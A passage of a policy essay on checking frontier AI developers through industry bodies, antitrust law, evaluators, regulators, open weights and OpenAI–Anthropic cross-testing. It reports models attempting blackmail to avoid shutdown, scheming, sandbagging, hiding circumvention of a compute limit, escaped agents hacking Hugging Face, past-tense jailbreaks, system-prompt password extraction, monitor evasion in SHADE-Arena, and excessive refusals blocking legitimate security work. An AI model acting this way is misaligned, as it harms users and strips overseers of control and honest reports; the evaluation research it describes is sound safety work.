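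FINRA's record is mixed even with that backing. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in "The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019). About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. We can't tell from these figures how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because there is no unsupervised industry to compare them with. But FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, so researchers could at least measure the problem.

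A self-regulatory body with real penalties may need a government agency above it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that letting a private body use such power unsupervised was probably unconstitutional. A voluntary body would avoid this problem, but any company it tried to punish could leave.

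### What the law lets rivals agree on

Competition law limits how far the companies could cooperate to check one another, even with the best intentions. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers under EU law, which also applies to foreign companies with customers in the EU. They concluded that careful design could keep these arrangements from raising serious concerns. But a mistake can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and private claims for damages can be larger still.

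A court would first ask whether the companies had coordinated, since a developer may delay its own model whenever it likes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty apply only when companies act together, though they need not have signed anything. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint was built from the companies' own public statements. Executives who publicly call for a joint slowdown may therefore be creating evidence against themselves.

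If the companies did coordinate, the next issue is what they shared or restricted.

| What rivals exchange or agree | Usual legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for testing models | Low | Each company still decides what to build and sell |
| Software vulnerabilities, attack techniques and accident reports | Low | The details help with defence and need not reveal business plans |
| Test results for unreleased models | Moderate | Results can reveal what a rival is about to launch |
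| Release dates, prices and future features | High | Rivals can use them to avoid competing |
| A joint delay or pause | High | The agreement itself limits what customers can buy |

The EU's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, list future product characteristics among the information that is riskiest for rivals to exchange. Companies that test each other's unreleased models could reduce that risk by sending the results to an independent body, or to a small safety team that does not talk to the people planning products.

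The last step is to justify a joint pause, which is awkward under American law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they said that racing makes their models unsafe.

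EU law leaves more room for such arguments. Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement that improves products or technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and substantial competition remains. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. It did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Similarly, a common safety standard for AI can become a ceiling if the companies agree not to exceed it.

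The two American antitrust agencies are still replacing the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. They opened an inquiry in February 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, and took comments until 21 May. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them for specific guidance on AI safety. The American Antitrust Institute urged them to drop "safety zones" for collaboration.

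Felstead describes several narrower ways to protect safety work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for qualifying joint research to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. A 2015 cybersecurity law created an antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats, and Congress could write a similar one for AI risks. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, which would be slower but need no new law.

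The companies have asked for something much broader, an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that request both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests.

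An outside authority would avoid much of the problem. If a regulator orders every developer to delay a dangerous kind of model, the companies can comply without agreeing on anything among themselves.

### Evaluators who need permission

Several outside organisations already test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, are government bodies. METR, a Californian nonprofit, and Apollo Research, founded in London, are private. All four have depended largely on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models.

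Some testers now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several may have to share one connection with a cap on its use, which rules out large experiments. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks these problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios.

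The same dependence can affect what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, because METR had received sensitive information. METR deserves credit for saying so, but readers cannot know what a less forthcoming evaluator might leave out.

Outside advice can still make a difference when a company is willing to listen. In 2025 Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 after finding how readily the model schemed and deceived. Although nothing required it to, Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, which it said had largely fixed the problem.

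Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. The UK institute has said its funding is £66 million a year, and OpenAI plans to spend several hundred times as much on compute in 2026.

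Testing just before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, as the July escapes suggest. An evaluator invited in for the last few days cannot prevent that harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, but an auditor hired by a company still has a reason to please it.

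### Powers in force and powers proposed

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess severe risks and report serious incidents. However, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover incidents like the July escapes, which happened during internal tests.

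Britain has expertise in AI but few powers over the companies that develop it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in British law. The government cannot, for example, insist on seeing a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment. In October 2026 ministers proposed a clause that would give them wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

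The three main bills before the US Congress in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
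| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, tests before internal use, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards solving the evaluators' problems, because government testers would not need an invitation and could start before a company used a model internally. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

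### Whether governments are up to it

The usual objection to an outside authority is that governments are too slow and know too little. House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months, so developers could easily release several models before the rules apply. British ministers have struggled to agree how far their rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

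Regulating in haste also causes problems. Clegg calls the EU's AI Act "a dog's dinner" because legislators drafted it before ChatGPT existed, then added rules for generative AI while the bill was moving through Parliament. A law that names particular techniques will become outdated quickly. Giving an agency general powers to inspect and halt models should work for longer, but it also gives officials more discretion to misuse.

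An agency that already has powers can act quickly. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 sooner than any committee of rival developers would likely have agreed to. But a quick decision can still be wrong, and a mistaken government order is harder to ignore than a competitor's mistaken complaint.

President Trump and other opponents of new rules also argue that restrictions would give China the advantage. An American regulator could at least cover every developer in the United States, which the three leading developers cannot do by agreement. Neither arrangement would cover a Chinese company that trains its models in China.

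Lack of expertise is harder to fix than lack of speed, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. A regulator can borrow some of them, as INPO does with plant staff, or make developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it. American aviation regulators went further and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators concluded that the regulator had supervised Boeing far too weakly. An AI authority without strong technical staff of its own could likewise have legal power over developers but be unable to tell when they were wrong.

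## The case for wide access as the check

People outside both government and the leading companies could supply some of the technical judgement that a regulator lacks, if they have access to the models. Supporters of wide access expect many examiners to find more faults than a few rivals would. They also argue that nobody can dominate if many people hold capable models, and that a developer behaves better when its users can leave.

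In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and 21 other organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. A company's business helps predict its position, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that only they hold.

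### Many examiners

If three rivals each have a 60% chance of finding a particular fault and search independently, all three will miss it 6.4% of the time. A hundred independent outsiders with only a 5% chance each will all miss it 0.6% of the time. But if the fault is more obscure and each outsider has a 1% chance, all hundred will miss it 37% of the time, and three skilled rivals may do better. Wide access therefore helps most with faults that an ordinary researcher could find.

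Outsiders may also think of problems that developers don't. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people harmed by a technology often notice what its makers missed. It cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces by sex. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study used the companies' commercial services, though, so it is better evidence for outside testing than for open weights.

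The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which anyone can read and correct. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for flaws. The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library used by much of the web, for about two years before researchers found it in 2014.

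### What downloadable weights allow

With API access, a tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. Someone who runs the model can also record its activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. A common technique is to collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell them apart. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the answer as dishonest if the total passes a threshold.

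Apollo Research did this with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The researchers trained probes on simple examples, then tested them on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses set off false alarms, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered it too weak for a robust defence. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine.

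A tester with a copy of the weights can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes earlier results on them impossible to reproduce. Their safety filters can block legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and so needed a model without filters.

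Retraining can reveal abilities that a model doesn't display. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team try to identify those models. Testers who could only converse with the models failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Further training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored a sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Some closed developers sell a retraining service, but they decide what customers can do with it.

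Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers who have a model's weights still need its training data, which is usually unpublished, to trace the source of a bias or check whether the model had already seen a benchmark's questions. Large models are also expensive to run, and the leading developers keep their best ones closed.

### Many holders of power

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". The worry is that whoever controls a far superior AI could do as they liked, however good their initial intentions. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," Zuckerberg writes (quoted in The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*). In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) also thinks broad participation is how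 to avoid catastrophe. He wants a public research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, which would give outsiders much more than old or small models.

This argument counts against a powerful regulator as well as a cartel of developers. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warns that a central authority is often the source of risk. He expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

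David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, wants AI systems to do much of the checking. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* he argues that only AIs will soon be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying, so people should reward them for reporting one another. Brin (2026) compares this to how rival lawyers, businesses and scientists hold each other accountable, though he admits that such rivalry has worked only imperfectly among humans.

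Brin's proposal needs more than wide access. Brin (2023) says the top AIs must be separate individuals before they can be rivals, and agrees that competition needs rules and referees. He wants people to "demand ID" from an AI before doing business with it. A million downloaded copies of one model would not meet these conditions, since they would all have the same faults and be hard to tell apart.

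A balance of power also has to last, and Buterin told the podcast 80,000 Hours that whether it does depends on how AI grows. If one system starts 10% ahead of another and both grow at the same constant percentage rate, the lead stays at 10%. But if a more capable system grows at a higher percentage rate, so that its capability x follows dx/dt = x², the lead widens. The leader is 22% ahead when the follower has doubled its starting capability, 83% ahead when the follower has reached five times that level, and eleven times as capable when the follower has reached ten times. If AI grows this way, access to last year's model would do little to restrain whoever has this year's.

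Buterin doesn't think spreading power is enough, even if growth is steady. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a self-appointed protector who takes permanent control. His alternative, "d/acc", is to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as secure software, air filtering and early detection of new viruses. In case dangerous AI arrives before these are built, he would consider requiring industrial AI chips to get weekly approval from three international bodies. If the bodies withheld it, the world would lose 90% to 99% of its available computing power for a year or two, and they could not exempt favoured users. So Buterin, a prominent advocate of decentralisation, would still keep a central emergency brake.

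The supply of open-weight models is fairly concentrated too. Earlier in 2026, Meta declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, and then promised to open a version of it, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Nvidia has been a major funder of open models, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects much of that funding to disappear. Nvidia still has a commercial reason to support open models, because a few dominant AI companies could design their own chips and stop buying its products. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models are unlikely to reduce the concentration in chips and computing, which every developer depends on.

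### Users who can leave

A customer who builds a business on one company's model has to accept its prices, its refusals and any decision to retire the model. Open weights give the customer an alternative, and the threat of leaving may be enough to make a developer behave better. The letter's signatories emphasise this protection against lock-in.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines what happens when customers leave a company. Their departure gets attention because it costs the company money, but it does not show what went wrong. It can also remove the people most likely to complain. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks, partly because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to road. If the most safety-conscious users abandon a careless AI developer, the ones who remain may put less pressure on it.

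When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face had to switch quickly to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

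This is good evidence that an alternative is useful, but Hugging Face left because the closed models were too cautious. Users will leave a developer over faults that hurt them, including excessive refusals. They have much less reason to leave over a danger to strangers, and some will prefer the model with fewer safeguards. User choice could push developers towards reliability and fair prices, but also towards weaker protections against misuse.

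### The marginal-risk test

The danger of an open-weight release depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what closed models, web searches and other existing tools already make possible. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk and applied them to software that automatically finds security flaws. They concluded that open models added little risk there, but AI has since become far better at finding such flaws.

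| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' answer in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers or governments find flaws automatically | AI agents can also carry out the break-in |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have tools that find flaws | Closed models find flaws far better, and attackers may misuse them |
| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | The same, plus AI that finds flaws for defenders |
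| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers using open models this way | Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only months |
| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models | Restricted releases give some defenders a head start |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Safeguards can lock defenders out, as at Hugging Face |

The added risk is probably no longer low for the most capable open-weight models. It depends heavily on whether defenders find and fix flaws during the months when only closed models have a new ability. Even if they do, equipment that nobody updates stays exposed, and an attacker with a private copy of a model has no developer watching for misuse.

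OpenAI measured marginal risk more directly before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker would. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It may have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI had an interest in this finding, but anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the experiment on the released weights.

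However, small additions can accumulate. If each new release raises the risk by 5% over what is already available, fifteen releases will more than double it, even though each one looked acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends setting a limit on total risk first. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test also leaves out unforeseen dangers and does not weigh risks against benefits.

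### When a release goes wrong

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can fix it for every user or switch the model off, but it can do neither with copies it has released. The letter's signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace.

This weakens the many-examiners argument for some kinds of fault. If outsiders find that an open-weight model writes insecure code, most users will want the corrected version. But if they find an easy way to make it help with a biological weapon, the people who want that help will keep the old version. By then, the discovery is useful mainly as a warning for the developer's next model.

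Attackers may also gain more than defenders. Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he worries about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

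NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* replies that keeping weights secret does not stop determined attackers, and that defenders need models they can run themselves. The Hugging Face incident supports both points, since closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped contain it. But the incident involved hacking, where defenders can often repair a flaw within days, so it is weak evidence about biology. Closed developers could also have given Hugging Face's security team special access. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

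Another reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the relevant text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might find much of what its developers had removed.

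## What developers found when they tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced only one exercise in which they tested each other's models by agreement. They ran the tests in June and July 2025 and published both reports on 27 August. Newer models have since replaced all six that they compared, so the scores are out of date. But the exercise remains the most direct evidence on whether a rival can find faults that a developer's own tests miss.

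### Models, tests and access

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. All of these models except GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could reason at length before answering. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

Neither company gave the other its weights or an unreleased model. OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through the public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that ran outside the models and would have interrupted the tests.

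OpenAI tested whether the models followed a business's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, and whether they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also checked whether the models made up facts or schemed, such as by lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on it.

Anthropic concentrated on long conversations and unusual situations. Its researchers used Claude-based agents to generate thousands of simulated interactions, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). An investigator agent also examined each model in 50 investigations of about 100 turns each. The researchers wrote other scenarios by hand, giving models the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

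| Behaviour | Tester | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping users do harm | Anthropic | o3, Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Endorsing users' delusions | Anthropic | o3 | Opus 4, GPT-4.1 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 (by often refusing to answer) | o3, o4-mini |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3, Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 with reasoning, o4-mini |

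### What Anthropic found

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm. They gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Claude Opus 4 sometimes helped too.

All the models showed some sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users too readily. In the worst cases, a model endorsed a simulated user's delusions, some of which were paranoid. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, usually after pushing back at first, so a test that stopped after one reply would usually have missed the problem.

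Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive. All of them also occasionally reported a simulated employer for large-scale crime, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the rest.

Anthropic measured sabotage with SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded most often, but mainly because they were better at carrying out long tasks in general. Once the researchers allowed for this, o4-mini looked relatively effective. For example, if one model could do 60% of the paired tasks and escaped notice half the time, it would succeed 30% of the time overall. A second model that could do only 30% of them but escaped notice two-thirds of the time would succeed just 20% of the time, despite being better at hiding.

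Anthropic's researchers were "not acutely concerned" about catastrophic sabotage or loss of control from any of the models. They were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3, which they judged better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures. Anthropic's decision to publish this suggests that it was not only trying to embarrass its competitor.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI put a password in each model's standing instructions and tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. In one failure, Opus 4 identified the attack and wrote that it would not comply, but then revealed the secret.

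To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions rephrased in the past tense. For example, they refused to explain how best to promote racism, but listed segregation laws and propaganda when asked which tactics had worked historically. OpenAI counted this as a failure, though much of the answer could have come from a school textbook. It had chosen questions about things its own policies prohibit, so the test partly measured how closely Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules. Rephrasing in the past tense also worked on o4-mini, which gave detailed advice on faking a restaurant's hygiene records.

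In another test, each model played a mathematics tutor who had to guide a student without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. Sonnet 4 and o3 both did well but had different weaknesses. o3 tended to give in to appeals to authority or kindness, such as a request on behalf of a blind learner, while Sonnet 4 was more easily persuaded that the tutoring rules had changed. This difference is encouraging for anyone worried that models will all fail in the same way.

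In the tests for invented facts, OpenAI turned off web browsing, and many of the questions were obscure. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they gave few false answers but also few correct ones. o3 refused far less often, and on questions about real people it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones.

On short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. If two models are each right half the time when they answer, one that answers all of 1,000 questions gives 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, while one that answers only 300 gives 150 of each. Someone who can check the answers may prefer the first model, but the second is safer for someone who will act on them unchecked. OpenAI preferred a refusal to a wrong answer when a model is unsure, but it also thought the Claude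 models' refusal rate limited their usefulness.

Anthropic found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the earlier finding because Anthropic counted refusals of requests that a model should have accepted, not refusals to answer factual questions it was unsure about.

OpenAI tested for scheming in 13 simulated work environments, developed with Apollo Research, and ran each model 100 times in each environment. In one of them, a supervisor granted access to a restricted tool only if the model promised not to use it, and the researchers then gave the model a strong reason to break the promise. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, average scheming rates were below 25% for all the models. Overall, there was almost no difference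 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

An average like this doesn't show how scheming was distributed across environments. A model that schemed in every run of one environment and never in the other 12 would average 7.7%, and so would a model that schemed in 7.7% of runs in every environment. OpenAI therefore also counted how many environments produced no scheming.

The models' written reasoning also differed. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret. After getting around a limit on its computing quota, it planned an explanation that would emphasise "technical nuances" and avoid admitting what it had done. A monitor that searched only for open statements of intent to deceive could have missed this plan.

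### What the exercise added

The results for o4-mini are probably the best argument for cross-testing. The model did well on OpenAI's jailbreak test and badly on Anthropic's misuse test. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies had found reasoning models such as o4-mini resistant to jailbreaks, but that leaves out o4-mini's poor result on the misuse test. The most likely explanation for the difference is that OpenAI mostly disguised a single forbidden request, while Anthropic often asked openly, sometimes after giving the model permissive standing instructions. A model trained to notice tricks may still comply with an open request.

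Even so, OpenAI did not describe any serious fault that Anthropic found as new to it, and said the weaknesses generally matched its existing research priorities. It already knew about sycophancy, since it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for making the model too flattering. The blackmail result was also unsurprising, because in June 2025 Anthropic had published similar findings on models from several developers, including OpenAI, which it had tested without any joint arrangement.

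OpenAI gained some tests it would probably not have thought of. It said Anthropic's scenarios on spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing went beyond the areas it usually prioritised, and the results mostly reassured it that its models behaved acceptably there. For Anthropic, the clearest practical lesson was probably about excessive refusals. For instance, Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to say where a well-known YouTuber had married, although the venue was public knowledge and Opus 4 named it.

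Cross-testing also exposed faults in the tests. OpenAI used an AI grader to score the jailbreak answers, and it made mistakes on every model, but more on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In one case, a simulated landlord asked for a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 advised using only lawful criteria and explained the landlord's duties under fair housing law, but the grader marked this as a failure. The grader scored blunt refusals more accurately than tactful ones, and OpenAI might have taken longer to notice this if it had tested only its own models.

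The effects of these tests are much harder to determine. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August and reported less sycophancy, fewer invented facts and better resistance to misuse. But Anthropic had finished its tests only about a month earlier, too little time to develop a flagship model, so most of these improvements must have come from work already under way. Anthropic also released its test materials for others to use, which may have had a longer-lasting effect than any of the scores.

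### Why the scores were hard to compare

OpenAI had developed many of its prompts by attacking its own models, which made Anthropic's models look better by comparison. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of possible prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers collect 100 prompts that defeat the first model and replay them on the second, the second will fail on only about ten. The second will then seem ten times as robust, even though the two are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledged this problem for its test of conflicting instructions, in which the Claude models beat o3. It had also designed nearly all the scheming environments against its own smaller reasoning models, yet the Claude models did no better there overall.

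A few grading errors could noticeably lower a model's score, because OpenAI's main jailbreak score covered only the tenth of responses graded most harmful, about 120 out of 1,200. If the grader wrongly marked 24 safe answers as completely harmful, all 24 would fall into that tenth, and a model with no real failures would score 0.8 instead of 1. After reading many of the answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that such errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

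Anthropic had a similar problem, because it relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results. A Claude grader might score Claude-like answers more highly, which would favour Anthropic's models. OpenAI's o3 still did better than Opus 4, but any such bias could have affected closer comparisons.

Each company also knew its own models better. OpenAI's models accept instructions from a developer through a separate channel that the Claude models lacked. OpenAI left this channel out to keep the comparison fair, which made the tests less like the way businesses actually used its models. When it restored the channel in the tutoring test, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. Anthropic gave the models instructions and tools in a plain-text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations, which may have hurt the reasoning models in particular. Some of Anthropic's tests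 also required writing the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue, which OpenAI's API did not allow outsiders to do.

A more basic limit was that the companies tested only public models, so neither could have used the findings to stop a bad release.

### Lost access and an unsigned agreement

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the tests in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, and that both companies said this was unrelated to the tests. Anthropic told WIRED at the time that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools in breach of a rule against building competing products with Claude. It said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

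Even if the timing was a coincidence, the dispute shows why this kind of access is easily lost. A competitor can use the same connection to look for safety faults, compare products or collect training data, and the model's owner may struggle to tell which. An agreement specifying the permitted uses would help.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to write an agreement to test each other's models in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the talks, and Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, summarised the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both companies would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a second-hand account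 that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them "for unknown reasons". Neither company had announced a signed agreement by early December 2026.

Ehsan, an investment writer, suggests some possible reasons. A rival that probes a model learns where it fails, and could use the model's answers for distillation. A written warning from a competitor might also be expensive later. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar at a conference in 2026, said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it.

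The concern about secrets seems weaker for this deal, since it covered only models that any customer could already query. The liability concern is more serious, though it also shows how cross-testing could work as a check. A company with a written warning on file would have to fix the fault or be ready to explain to a court why it didn't. That helps the public, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to advise against receiving such warnings. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably can't remain voluntary, because the companies that take part accept a risk that the others avoid. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", but praising it commits a company to much less than signing a contract does.

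The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could revive the idea of developers testing each other's models. The Information reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is unclear how much the public would learn from any new tests. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. They might want the same control over what other developers publish about them.

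### Testing rivals without an agreement

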